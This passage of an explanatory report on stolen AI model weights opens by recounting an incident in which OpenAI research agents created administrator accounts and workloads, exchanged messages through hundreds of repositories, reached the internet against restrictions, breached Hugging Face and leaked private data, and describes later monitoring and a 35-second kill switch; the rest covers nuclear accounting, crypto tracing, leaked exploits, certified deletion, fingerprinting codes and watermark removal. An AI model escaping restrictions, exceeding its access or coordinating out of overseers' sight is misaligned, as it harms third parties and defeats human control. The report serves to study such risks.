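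In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders stopped six workloads that the agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used to exchange messages. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving this family of research models and locked down the weights. Six days later, on 29 July, they found another version from the same family still in use at a low volume on OpenAI's own machines. OpenAI moved the saved versions to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the keys that protect them.

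OpenAI also had earlier warnings. In late May a team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June staff investigated an alert and advised that the test could continue. OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That claim rests on a test after the incident, which OpenAI had by then used to improve its monitors, so the monitors might do less well against an unfamiliar kind of attack.

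### Stopping a model within 35 seconds

After the incident, OpenAI told responders to pause any activity that triggered one of its most severe alerts unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. In September, a research model found a gap in its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this and a reviewer acknowledged the alert. Staff expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and someone shut it down manually about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

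OpenAI has since introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping such jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system covers every research job that uses a model's output. Each job has an identifier, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission before generating anything. Once someone decides to stop a job, the model's output ends within 35 seconds. It can take this long because the software briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking again for every request. The job's program may keep running, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes, but it gets no more output from the model. Output also stops if Control Room fails.

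Control Room works much like revoking a key, but it uses the job identifier instead. The 35 seconds begin when someone decides to act, so they exclude the time needed to notice a problem and agree that it is serious, which took weeks in the message board case. OpenAI has not published independent test results or said how often it has used the system, according to CIOL. The check also has to be part of the software that runs the model, so it would not stop a thief who ran stolen weights elsewhere on software without it.

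### What revocation cannot undo

Revoking access does not recover answers an intruder has already received or data they have already copied. OpenAI's agents downloaded four private code repositories from Hugging Face and put some private test data into a public dataset, and replacing the credentials afterwards undid neither. Hugging Face was fortunate that OpenAI had records of its agents' actions and was willing to share them, which a criminal group would be unlikely to do.

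Sellers also replace the keys that victims cancel. Some promise customers a free replacement if a provider blocks an account, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a summary of Financial Times reporting, and underground markets offer access at discounts of up to 97%. The group that Fireworks linked to its October break-in resells this kind of access, and a single breach at a supplier like Fireworks can provide the keys of many companies.

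Infor.pl reports that average prices for AI accounts on underground forums more than doubled in 2026. Revocation may have made working accounts scarcer, but growing demand could explain the increase just as well, since @IT reports that the numbers of buyers and sellers have both risen sharply.

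## How missing nuclear material, stolen cryptocurrency and leaked hacking tools are tracked

Nobody can cancel a stolen weight file the way a provider can cancel a stolen key. Most of the weight leaks on public record involved people who wanted the files to spread, but other fields have more experience with thieves who hide what they took. Inspectors have accounted for plutonium and uranium for more than half a century, investigators trace stolen cryptocurrency through public records, and security companies have dealt with leaked hacking tools. An owner's options after each kind of loss depend largely on whether a thief can copy what was taken and whether outsiders can see where it is or who is using it.

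### Accounting for plutonium and uranium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), based in Vienna, inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons. Each site keeps books on its plutonium and uranium, much as a shop does on its stock, and at the end of each period its staff measure what is actually there. Inspectors call the difference between the books and the measurement "material unaccounted for", or MUF. The formula in the US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for* amounts to this:

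MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg, ships 40 kg and measures 108 kg at the end:

- 100 kg + 50 kg − 40 kg − 108 kg = 2 kg

If the plant only stores countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the result should be zero, and any other figure means that someone has made a mistake or an item is missing. Some gap is expected at a plant that processes powders and liquids, because instruments are imperfect and some material sticks to pipes or ends up in waste.

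Inspectors therefore compare the gap with its standard error, a measure of how far measurement mistakes typically push the result from the truth. If the standard error here is 1 kg, then under the conventions in the IAEA's 2022 glossary, they can be about 95% confident that the true loss lies within two standard errors of the measured gap, so between 0 and 4 kg. The plant may have lost nothing, or as much as half the amount the IAEA considers enough for a possible bomb.

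The IAEA usually accepts only a small chance of a false alarm, for example 1%. At that level, a test that looks only for losses would raise an alarm at about 2.33 kg in this example. A 2 kg gap would not set it off, although measurement error alone would produce a gap at least that large in only about one balance in 44. If somebody had taken 2 kg, the test would miss it about 63% of the time, but it would almost never miss a loss of 8 kg.

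The IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium is 8 kg, the approximate amount for which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. In *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, Moore (2025) says it is wrong to call this the minimum needed for a bomb, though people often do. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and Moore describes the agency as chronically underfunded. The choice of 8 kg therefore depends partly on what the inspectors can afford to look for.

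A thief might take 2 kg in each of four periods to stay below the alarm every time. Inspectors also add up the gaps across periods to catch this. If the errors in the four balances are independent, they partly cancel out, and the combined standard error is 2 kg. The alarm for the total would then be at about 4.7 kg, and a loss of 8 kg would set it off about 95% of the time. But if the error comes from a badly calibrated instrument that is wrong by the same amount each time, the combined standard error is 4 kg, and the chance of catching the thief falls to about 37%.

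Missing material is harder to detect at large plants. Japan's reprocessing plant at Rokkasho has a design capacity of roughly 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. A 1% standard error on that amount would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. In 2003, Japan reported that its smaller Tokai plant had recovered 206 kg less plutonium over 25 years than expected. After recalculating, officials attributed most of the difference to waste, radioactive decay and overestimates of the fuel's plutonium content, which left 59 kg unexplained. Nobody has shown that any of it was stolen, but the accounts alone could not rule out theft.

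The books can also be false. A thief may leave the records untouched and put dummy fuel assemblies where the real ones were, so inspectors have to measure a sample of the items. The IAEA's glossary gives a formula for how many:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of items, D is the number of dummies the inspectors want to be able to catch, and β is the chance they accept of missing all of them. The formula would also work for a warehouse of chips. If 100 of 10,000 chips are dummies, inspectors who check 228 at random have a 90% chance of finding at least one dummy. If only one chip is a dummy, they have to check 9,000 for the same chance of finding it.

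None of this arithmetic helps with stolen weights, because copying them leaves no gap to measure.

### How much stolen radioactive material comes back

The IAEA also runs the Incident and Trafficking Database, to which 145 countries voluntarily report nuclear and other radioactive material that has escaped official control. They reported 4,626 incidents between 1993 and the end of 2025, including 730 thefts or attempted thefts, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). Almost 55% of the thefts happened during transport, as did nearly 70% of those in the past decade.

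Authorities have not recovered the material in more than 59% of the thefts in transit, or roughly 240 of 400, according to Nuclear Engineering International. An earlier article in the magazine, *Lost nuclear materials increasingly not recovered*, gave a recovery rate of 34% for all material lost or stolen between 1995 and 2007, and 25% for the last four of those years. Most missing nuclear material is therefore not recovered, even though it gives off radiation and cannot be copied.

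These averages make the danger look greater than it is, because most of the stolen items are weak radioactive sources from industrial or medical equipment, which thieves may take for their scrap value. Authorities search harder for the dangerous ones. The IAEA (2019) described the recovery rate as high for the three most hazardous of its five categories. For most incidents in the other two, it had no follow-up report confirming recovery, though some of those sources may have been recovered without anyone reporting it. The 2024 figures fit this pattern. A summary by the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA) lists 20 thefts. Eighteen involved weak sources, ten of which were still missing. Authorities had recovered the sources in the two more serious cases.

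Thefts of material that could go into a weapon are much rarer. Most seizures of such material have involved grams, and the last one involving kilograms was in 1994, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). The IAEA noted in 2019 that in some cases there were signs that the seized material was a sample from a larger unsecured stockpile. Investigators who find stolen weights on a server similarly worry that there are other copies elsewhere. With plutonium, though, they can measure what is left at the suspected source, and the missing material is a fixed number of kilograms that can only be in one place at a time.

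The number of incidents reported each year is a poor guide to how many thefts occur. Reports rose from 147 in 2024 to 236 in 2025, which the IAEA attributes to late reports of older incidents, and only 34 of the 145 countries reported anything in 2025. Reports of stray material also increased between 2003 and 2005, as countries installed radiation detectors at borders and scrapyards. Much of that material had presumably been passing through unnoticed before. A disk of stolen model weights doesn't set off a border detector, and a thief can also send the weights electronically.

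### Following stolen cryptocurrency

Cryptocurrency is digital, like a weight file, but a thief who takes a coin leaves the owner without it. Thousands of computers keep and check a public ledger of how much each address holds. Spending the coins at an address requires its private key, a secret number. Anyone can copy the key, but once somebody has used it to send the coins elsewhere, the network rejects any attempt to spend them again from the old address. Every transfer stays on the ledger for anyone to read, though the ledger shows addresses and not names.

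In February 2025 hackers whom the FBI linked to North Korea stole about $1.5 billion in ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, from the exchange Bybit. They quickly swapped most of it for bitcoin, which the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* describes as harder to trace. Ethereum keeps a running balance for each address, as a bank does for each account, while tracing bitcoin is more like following individual banknotes. By 4 March the hackers had converted 83% of the ether and spread the proceeds over 6,954 bitcoin addresses, according to the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog.

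Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, published running totals. His percentages, with dollar amounts worked out from his figure of $1.4 billion for the whole theft, were:

| | 4 March 2025 | 21 April 2025 | In dollars, 21 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still traceable | 77% | 68.57% | about $960 million |
| "Gone dark" | 20% | 27.59% | about $386 million |
| Frozen | 3% | 3.84% | about $54 million |

ForkLog reports that most of the funds investigators could no longer trace had passed through mixers. A mixer pools coins from many people and pays out different ones, which breaks the link between sender and recipient. The thieves then moved coins to other networks and sold them through private dealers. Over seven weeks, Bybit and its partners raised the frozen share by less than one percentage point, while the traceable share fell by more than eight. "Traceable" means only that investigators could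 see which address held the coins. They could not seize or freeze those coins without the thief's private key or help from someone with the power to block a transfer.

The theft from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, had a better outcome. On the evening of 29 October 2026, hackers emptied many of its internet-connected wallets, most of them within about 20 minutes. Binance put the loss at around $6.3 billion, more than four times what Bybit lost. UA.News' *Where Did Binance's $6.3 Billion Go* (2026) cites researchers who traced about $6.36 billion across ten networks, including $3.79 billion on Ethereum and $1.47 billion in bitcoin. The FBI attributed this theft to North Korea as well.

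Much of the stolen cryptocurrency was in stablecoins, tokens that a company issues and promises to exchange for ordinary money, usually dollars. The issuer can freeze its own tokens at any address. Tether had frozen nearly $1.57 billion within a day (The Korea Times, *Hackers steal $6.3 bil. from Binance in record heist*, 2026). Circle's total passed $1.1 billion over the following days (The Korea Times, *Binance clients pull $4.7 billion after hack as crypto world studies fallout*, 2026). Together the two froze about 42% of the stolen funds. The Block's *Binance*, an account favourable to the exchange, puts the share frozen by all issuers at roughly half.

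The large freeze was possible because Tether and Circle had built the power to freeze tokens into their systems before the theft. Bybit had lost ether, which has no issuer who can freeze it, so the larger freeze in the Binance case doesn't necessarily mean Binance's investigators were better at tracing. Freezing money also doesn't by itself recover it. Early in November, the analysis firm Elliptic still saw about $3.24 billion at addresses linked to the theft, a figure that may include frozen tokens. Binance repaid its customers from its own funds.

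The ledger also helps with attribution. An independent investigator known as ZachXBT found that money from the Binance theft and from a September theft at another exchange, Bitget, had ended up at the same address. Binance's co-chief executive, Richard Teng, said the intruders had used software that erased its own traces as it ran, which made the break-in harder to reconstruct. The intruders could not erase the transfers from the ledger. A developer whose weights have been copied has no such record and must rely on traces left by the break-in, which an intruder can delete.

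In 2021, a thief took about $610 million from Poly Network, a service for moving coins between networks, and returned almost all of it, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Binance hit by record USD 6.3 billion hack*. Anyone could check on the ledger that the coins were back and that the thief no longer had them. A thief who returned a file of model weights could keep a copy, and the owner would have only a promise that no other copy existed. Whether anyone could prove that promise is a separate problem in the theory of deletion.

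### Making a stolen hacking tool less useful

Hacking tools are a closer match for weights. Both are files that anyone can copy, the owner keeps the original after a theft, and no ledger records who has the copies. Many hacking tools contain an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a particular flaw in other software. After a leak, the owner cannot get the copies back but can try to make the tool less effective.

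On 8 December 2020, FireEye, an American security company, announced that intruders had stolen the tools of its "red team", which attacks clients' networks with permission to find weaknesses. It also published more than 300 detection rules that security software could use to recognise the tools. Each rule describes something characteristic of a tool, such as a sequence of bytes in its code or a pattern in the traffic it sends, so FireEye could help others spot the tools without giving them away. The company listed 16 known flaws that the tools exploited, so that organisations could fix those first. Fixes already existed for every flaw the tools used.

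Flaws on a published list stay open until someone installs the fixes. Two weeks after the list came out, the security company Qualys counted about 7.5 million cases still open on its customers' machines, nearly all of them in Microsoft products. A thief can also alter a tool until the detection rules no longer match it, just as a small change to a weight file gives it a new hash.

FireEye saw no evidence at the time that anyone had used the tools in an attack, and no major outbreak using them followed. It is hard to know how much the rules helped prevent one. The American government later blamed the break-in on Russia's foreign intelligence service, which had capable tools of its own and no obvious reason to give FireEye's to criminals.

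In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began offering hacking tools that experts soon linked to the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications for the United States. On 14 April 2017 the group published a batch that included EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in the way Windows computers share files. Microsoft had released a patch on 14 March. According to the Washington Post, the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw after learning of the theft.

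On 12 May, 59 days after the patch, a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread between unpatched computers, locking users' files and demanding payment. It hit more than 200,000 computers in some 150 countries and disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. It slowed down mainly because Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, registered a web address he had found in its code. The program checked that address first and stopped if it got an answer. Defenders cannot count on attackers to include such a check. In late June, more than three months after the patch, another destructive program, NotPetya, was still spreading to unpatched machines through the same exploit.

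Microsoft's patch protected the computers that had it from EternalBlue. If Microsoft had not released it a month earlier, every Windows machine with file sharing switched on would have been exposed on the day the tool leaked. WannaCry still spread because many people had not installed the patch, including some who ran versions of Windows so old that Microsoft at first offered them no free fix. An owner who wants to contain a theft this way depends on thousands of strangers to install the fix.

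In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a hacking group it called Buckeye, which other researchers have linked to China, was using versions of the NSA's tools by March 2016, five months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec thought the group might have rebuilt the tools from traces it captured when the NSA used them. If so, Buckeye did not need to break into the NSA, and nothing there would have shown a theft. Distillation poses a similar problem for the owners of models.

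A developer could borrow part of this approach. If thieves stole a model as good at finding software flaws as Claude Mythos, the developer could use its own copy to look for the flaws the thieves are likely to find, and report them to the software's maintainers. Each repair would make the stolen copy a little less useful for breaking into systems. But patching would do less against a stolen model than against a leaked exploit, because an exploit depends on one flaw, while a model can help with thousands of different tasks. Some of these, such as writing convincing fraudulent emails, don't depend on software flaws at all. The developer would also have to tell others about the theft quickly, as FireEye did.

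### Should weights be treated like fissile material?

People who worry about stolen models sometimes say developers should guard weights as governments guard fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium in a nuclear weapon. This is sensible advice for preventing theft. Producing fissile material is the hardest part of building a simple bomb, and a thief who steals it skips that step, just as one who steals weights skips the training. Owners of either can also limit how many places hold it, watch everyone who goes near it and require two people to approve a transfer. RAND recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems.

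Part of nuclear accounting also works for model weights. A developer can keep a register of its authorised copies and check it regularly, which would reveal a forgotten backup or a copy that a supplier should have deleted. Nuclear inspectors would call this checking that a declaration is correct. In the early 1990s, after discovering undeclared material in some countries, the IAEA decided that it also had to check whether declarations were complete.

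It is harder to check that a list of declared holdings is complete for model weights than for plutonium. A country that makes plutonium in secret needs a reactor and a chemical plant, and the work leaves microscopic particles that inspectors can collect by wiping a surface with a cloth. An undeclared copy of a model can be kept on a single disk. Inspectors could visit every site on a developer's list and find every authorised copy in order, yet still not detect a copy in another country.

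Inspectors can tolerate some uncertainty about plutonium because a few missing grams aren't enough to make a bomb. With model weights, a thief needs only one complete copy and can make a hundred more within hours. There is also less time to react. The IAEA estimates that turning plutonium metal into finished weapon components would take 7 to 10 days, or one to three months if the plutonium is still in spent fuel, and it uses such estimates to decide how often to inspect. Someone who has the weights and suitable machines can start using the model the same day.

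Weights have more in common with the design of a nuclear weapon. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Britain imprisoned him in 1950, but Soviet scientists still had the information. Governments still try to keep weapon designs secret, but they have since relied heavily on controlling plutonium and enriched uranium, because a design is useless without the material. Compute plays the same role for a stolen model, which can't run without it.

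AI chips resemble nuclear material much more than weights do, because a stock count can show that some are missing. The resemblance is still loose, because chip makers have sold millions of chips for ordinary purposes, smugglers already move them across borders, and a thief needs only a few to run one copy of a model. Chip controls can therefore do more to limit how widely a thief uses a stolen model than to prevent its use.

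| What is lost | Can a thief copy it? | What outsiders can see | What can limit the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or uranium | No | Gaps in the accounts, radiation, particles left on surfaces | Finding and seizing the material |
| Cryptocurrency | No; once spent, a coin has a new holder | Every transfer, but not the holder's name | Freezes, where a company issues the token |
| Hacking tools | Yes | Attacks, if somebody recognises the tool | Patches and detection rules, where people install them |
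| Model weights | Yes | Public copies and services; a private copy may leave no sign | Takedowns of public copies, repairs to software the model could attack, limits on compute |
| AI chips | No | Gaps in a stock count, serial numbers, shipping papers | Recovering or disabling the chips |

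## What can be proved about copies, deletion and ownership

Someone who deletes a stolen model cannot prove it, unlike the thief who returned Poly Network's coins. Better tools won't change this, because the obstacle is mathematical. Other mathematical results limit how well an owner can trace a leak or recognise a stolen model, though some rest on assumptions that don't fit model weights well.

### Why nobody can prove that a file is gone

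No procedure can prove to an owner that a thief has deleted every copy of stolen weights, whether the thief has to answer questions, run a program that the owner supplies or send back a certificate. Before starting, the thief can copy the weights to a disk, set it aside and follow the procedure honestly with the other copy. The owner then receives exactly the same messages as from a thief who kept no copy. Better cryptography doesn't help, because this is true whatever the messages contain.

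Victims of data theft sometimes pay for a promise that the stolen data will be deleted. PowerSchool, an American maker of school software, paid the hackers who took its data in December 2024 and received a video that supposedly showed them deleting it. In May 2025 someone used data from the same theft to extort individual school districts.

### An exception for quantum data

Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, compare deletion to returning a locked safe. Someone who returns the safe without ever having had the key can't read what was inside, even if the key later becomes public. The comparison fails for an ordinary encrypted file because the recipient may have kept a copy.

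Unlike ordinary data, an unknown quantum state can't be copied perfectly, because the laws of physics prevent it. In Broadbent and Islam's scheme, the sender stores random bits in particles and secretly chooses between two ways of writing each bit. Reading a particle the same way it was written gives the correct bit, while reading it the other way gives a random result and destroys the original. The sender scrambles the message with the bits written the first way and uses the rest only as a check.

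The recipient deletes the message by reading every particle the second way, then sends the results to the sender, who compares the check bits with a private record. A recipient who had kept the message by reading every particle the first way would have to guess every check bit. With 20 check bits, the chance of guessing them all is 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million.

The sender has to hold back the key until the results arrive, because a recipient who has the key and the particles at once can read the message and still produce a convincing certificate. The original scheme also works for only one message per key, and both sides have to keep their secrets private. *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (2021) extends the idea to public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message, and to senders with ordinary computers and communication lines. *Quantum Proofs of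 Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) describes work by Khurana and Bartusek in which a deleted message stays hidden even from someone with unlimited computing power.

None of this helps once a thief can run a model, because the thief already has the weights in readable form. The method would suit an encrypted backup that a storage company never needs to open, although encrypting a one-terabyte file directly would take more than eight trillion particles.

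### Clearing one machine

An owner may still be able to prove that one particular machine no longer holds the file. This could be useful when police seize a server or a supplier agrees to wipe a customer's model. *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) describes such a method for small wireless sensors that might contain malicious software.

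The verifier, a computer the owner trusts, sends enough random data to fill all the device's writable memory. The device computes a keyed hash of the data (a hash that also depends on a secret number, the key) and sends it back. The verifier does the same calculation and compares the answers. If they match, the random data must have filled the memory and left no room for the old file.

The data must be random so that the device can't compress it. If the verifier sent only zeros, the device could record that fact and keep its existing data. With an ordinary hash, the device could also process each piece as it arrived and then discard it. Perito and Tsudik prevent this by using the last part of the random data as the hash's key, so the device can't begin the calculation until it has received all the data.

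Their sensors had 644 kilobytes of memory. Sending the random data took about 59 seconds, and computing the keyed hash took another 28 to 95 seconds, depending on the formula. For a server with 1.08 TB of storage on a line of 10 gigabits per second, the sending time would be:

- 1.08 TB × 8 = 8.64 terabits
- 8.64 terabits ÷ 10 gigabits per second = 864 seconds, or about 14 minutes

A server with 30 TB of disks would need 6 hours and 40 minutes, and in both cases the hash takes extra time.

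The verifier can save some of that time by asking for a keyed hash of a random sample of blocks. If the device failed to store m of its d blocks and the verifier checks t of them, the chance of noticing is:

P = 1 − (1 − m/d)^t

In Perito and Tsudik's example, a device keeps 51 of its 5,120 blocks and the verifier checks 512. The formula gives a 99.4% chance of catching the device (they print 99.94%, apparently an error). Checking only a sample is riskier when looking for malicious software, which can fit into a few blocks, than when looking for a model, because 1% of a model's weights is of little use.

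The guarantee holds only if the verifier knows exactly how much memory the device has. This is easier to establish for a sensor than for an AI server, which holds data in main memory, in its AI chips and on its disks. Solid-state disks also have spare capacity that ordinary commands can't reach. One overlooked two-terabyte disk could hold the entire model. The method also relies on a small program in read-only memory that an intruder cannot change, and it assumes that nobody has altered the hardware.

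The device must also work alone, or it could forward the random data to another machine to compute the answer. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) guards against this by timing the replies. The verifier requests one randomly chosen block at a time and rejects any answer that arrives too late to have come from the device itself. Light travels 300 metres in a microsecond, so a helper more than 150 metres away could not contribute to a reply that arrives within a microsecond. In a data centre, the helper might be the next server in the rack, so investigators would do better to unplug the network cables. Another protocol in the paper avoids the long transfer of random data by sending a short seed, from which the device computes the data that fills its memory.

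Even a flawless result clears only that device and says nothing about copies elsewhere.

### Tracing a leak to one recipient

When each customer's copy carries a different watermark, a short mark is enough to trace a leak by one recipient acting alone. Ten bits give 1,024 combinations, enough to distinguish 1,000 customers. The mark identifies which customer's copy leaked, but that customer may be innocent, since an intruder may have stolen the file.

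Recipients who work together can compare their copies, see where the marks differ and edit those places. A fingerprinting code is a set of marks designed to survive this. Despite the name, these marks are watermarks, because the owner adds them before the leak. The theory is usually based on the "marking assumption" that colluders can change a mark only where their copies differ.

Even under that assumption, the owner can't always be certain who leaked a copy. Suppose Anna's copy carries the mark 110, Ben's 101 and Carla's 011, and a copy marked 111 leaks. Anna and Ben could have made it together, because both have a 1 in the first position and they can choose either value in the other two, where their marks differ. So could Anna and Carla, or Ben and Carla. Each of the three is absent from one of these pairs, so any one of them might be innocent.

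The computer scientists Dan Boneh and James Shaw therefore accepted a small chance of error and designed codes that keep it as low as the owner wants. The length of their codes grew with the fourth power of the number of colluders. Gábor Tardos later reduced this to the square and proved that no code's length could grow more slowly, according to *Nearest neighbor decoding for Tardos fingerprinting codes* (2019).

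*Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* (Laarhoven and de Weger, 2011) describes how an improved Tardos scheme works. For each position in the code, the owner secretly draws a probability p, usually close to 0 or 1, and gives each recipient a 1 with that probability. When a copy leaks, the owner compares its code with every recipient's and computes a score for each recipient. A match on a rare symbol adds more to the score than a match on a common one.

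At a position where p is 0.1 and the leaked copy has a 1, recipients who also have a 1 gain √(0.9/0.1) = 3 points, and the others lose √(0.1/0.9) = 1/3 of a point. An innocent recipient has a 10% chance of gaining 3 points and a 90% chance of losing a third of a point, which averages to zero. The average is also zero if the leaked copy has a 0. Colluders therefore cannot raise a particular innocent person's expected score, however they combine their copies, as long as they don't know that person's code. The colluders' own scores rise because they had to build the leaked code from their own codes. The owner accuses anyone whose total passes a threshold.

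Laarhoven and de Weger prove that the following number of positions is enough:

length = 23.79 × c² × ln(n/ε)

Here c is the largest number of colluders the owner wants to withstand, n is the number of recipients, ε is the accepted chance of accusing anyone innocent, and ln is the natural logarithm. For 1,000 recipients, up to five colluders and a one in a thousand chance of a false accusation:

- n/ε = 1,000 ÷ 0.001 = 1,000,000, and ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8
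- 23.79 × 5² × 13.8 ≈ 8,200 positions

At that length, innocent users' scores average zero with a standard deviation of about 91, the threshold is about 557, and the colluders' scores average roughly 1,100. Tardos's original version would need about 34,500 positions for the same case. For very large groups of colluders, Laarhoven and de Weger's constant falls from 23.79 to about 4.93.

Planning for ten colluders instead of five quadruples the code length to about 32,900 positions. Having 100,000 recipients instead of 1,000 lengthens it by only a third. The number of colluders, c, matters so much because each colluder in a larger group contributes a smaller share of the leaked code. A colluder's score grows with the length divided by c, while the random scatter grows with the square root of the length, so the length has to grow with c² for the score to stand out by the same margin.

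Peikert, shelat and Smith's *Lower Bounds for Collusion-Secure Fingerprinting* shows that no design can avoid this growth when the owner wants a very low error rate. The proof extends the problem with Anna, Ben and Carla to a group of c + 1 people, any c of whom might have made the leak. The colluders fill each position by tossing a coin weighted according to how many of their copies have a 1 there. If the code is too short, the results look much the same whichever person was left out.

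### Codes in model weights

The marking assumption is doubtful for weights. Thieves can add small random changes to every number in the file, including where their copies agree, and may damage marks they never noticed. *The Blob* (Škorić and Michiels, 2020), a study of keys for pay television, finds that if colluders can erase a fraction e of the marks they can't see, the code has to be 1/(1 − e)² times as long. If they could erase half of these marks, it would have to be four times as long.

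Colluders can also average the weights of their copies, which is easy and often gives a working model. *BlackCATT* (2026) examines this in federated learning, where several participants jointly train a model and each receives a copy. Ordinary marks did not reliably trace a leaked average to the participants who made it. *Averaging Collusion Breaks Traceability in Personalized Neural Audio Watermarking* (2026) found that averaging marked recordings can produce the mark of a user who had nothing to do with the leak. A similar error with weights would be worse than a failed trace, because it could lead an owner to sue an innocent customer.

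A model must also have room for a long code. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) says that existing marks for image models may hold too few bits, and proposes making any combined copy unusable instead. Large language models have far more weights, but even the 128-bit mark that researchers have put into a model's weights is much shorter than the 8,200 positions in the example.

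In *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Liu, Shin and Wang (2026) adapt Tardos's idea to models that send each token to a few of many specialised parts, called experts. They train a set of small add-ons once and merge a different combination into each customer's copy. When the owner enters a secret phrase, the add-ons change which experts the model uses, and the pattern reveals the customer's code. Across five models, the method identified the right customer in up to 100% of white-box tests and at least 98.8% of black-box tests.

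Liu and colleagues also report that the method still works when a limited number of customers average their copies. That limit depends on the code and on how many customers there are. One example code in their study has eight symbols with six possible values each, which allows about 1.7 million codes. That is plenty for tracing a lone leaker, but a code this short has little of the redundancy that makes a Tardos code resist large groups. They also assume that the thief can't afford large-scale distillation, which seems reasonable for a customer who breaks a licence but not for a government.

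### Removing a watermark

Some developers put watermarks into a model's answers, for example by making the model choose certain words slightly more often. Hanlin Zhang and colleagues proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) that, under certain assumptions, it is impossible to make a "strong" watermark of this kind, meaning one that nobody can remove without noticeably reducing the quality of the answer.

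To remove a watermark, the attacker needs a way to judge whether an answer is still good and a way to make small changes that often leave it good. The attacker keeps changing the text and undoes any change that makes it worse. If the changes can eventually lead from one good answer to almost any other, the result is close to a random choice among all the good answers. Most good answers can't carry the watermark, because otherwise the owner's test would also flag text that the model never wrote. The attacker doesn't need the secret key or any knowledge of how the watermark works. Zhang and colleagues used this method to remove three existing text watermarks with little loss of quality.

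The theorem concerns individual answers and does not show that a thief can remove a mark from the weights. A thief could try the same approach on the weights, changing them a little and testing the model each time. But getting from one good model to another is much harder than getting from one good paragraph to another. Small random changes leave the model close to the original, and reaching an unrelated model of equal quality might take about as much computation as training one.

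In *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (2024), Miranda Christ and colleagues showed how to watermark a model's weights. They add small secret random amounts to some of the numbers in the model's last layer, which makes each token slightly more or less likely. The owner can later look for the same pattern in the suspect's weights or in a large enough sample of its text. A thief who doesn't know the pattern can only obscure it with more random changes, which also damage the model. In their experiments, adding enough noise to halve the detection rate reduced the model's quality score to zero.

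The proof assumes that the attacker has limited knowledge of the original weights. Someone with both the marked and unmarked versions could subtract one from the other and find the pattern. An intruder who reaches a developer's training systems may well find an unmarked version there, so the developer would have to add the mark early and restrict access to earlier versions. The proof also does not cover distillation, because a model that a rival trains from scratch has new weights.

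Both results can hold for the same model. A thief could remove the watermark from each piece of text before publishing it, while the stolen weights that produced the text still carried the mark.

### Searching millions of models

An owner looking for stolen copies on hosting sites has to test a great many unrelated models. Suppose the test has a false positive rate of one in a million, and the owner runs it on two million models:

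- 2,000,000 × 0.000001 = 2 wrong accusations, on average

The chance of at least one wrong accusation is about 86%. If the sites also hold one real copy and the test finds it, the owner can expect about three matches, two of them false. A match in such a search is therefore probably false, although the same result would be strong evidence against a model the owner already suspected for other reasons.

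Owners can lower the rate by requiring more evidence. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, calculate this for secret question-and-answer pairs that an owner trains into a model in advance. If the owner picks each answer at random from k plausible ones, an unrelated model has at most a 1/k chance of giving it. For an owner who tests M pairs and claims the model when more than m match, they prove that:

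false positive rate ≤ exp(−(2/M) × (m − M/k)²)

With 100 pairs and three plausible answers to each, requiring more than 60 matches keeps the rate of wrong accusations below about 0.7 in a million, so the expected number among two million models is at most 1.3. Requiring more than 70 matches reduces that expected number to less than 1/200,000. The stricter rule would miss a stolen copy that still gave 65 of the answers after the thief had retrained it.

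Experiments alone can hardly establish false-alarm rates this low. If a test raises no false alarm on 1,000 unrelated models, the result shows with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 0.3%. At that rate, the test could still wrongly flag 6,000 of two million models. Showing a rate of one in a million in the same way would take about three million unrelated models. Many hosted models also descend from the same few open ones, so a test that wrongly flags one model may flag its whole family. Establishing a very low rate therefore requires a calculation like that of Nasery and colleagues, which derives the probabilities from the owner's random choices.

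Such a calculation applies only if the owner chose the secret before seeing the suspect model. Otherwise, someone could ask any model 100 questions and present its answers as a secret mark. To rule this out, an owner can deposit a dated hash of the questions and answers with a third party before releasing the model, and reveal the questions and answers when making an accusation. Anyone can then recompute the hash to check that the owner has not changed them.

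## Experiments on recognising a stolen model from its weights

Changing one weight changes a file's hash, so an owner who finds a suspect model has to compare its weights with those of the original. Researchers call this a white-box test because the examiner can read the suspect model's weights. Some of these tests look for a watermark that the owner added before the theft, while others use patterns that training leaves in every model.

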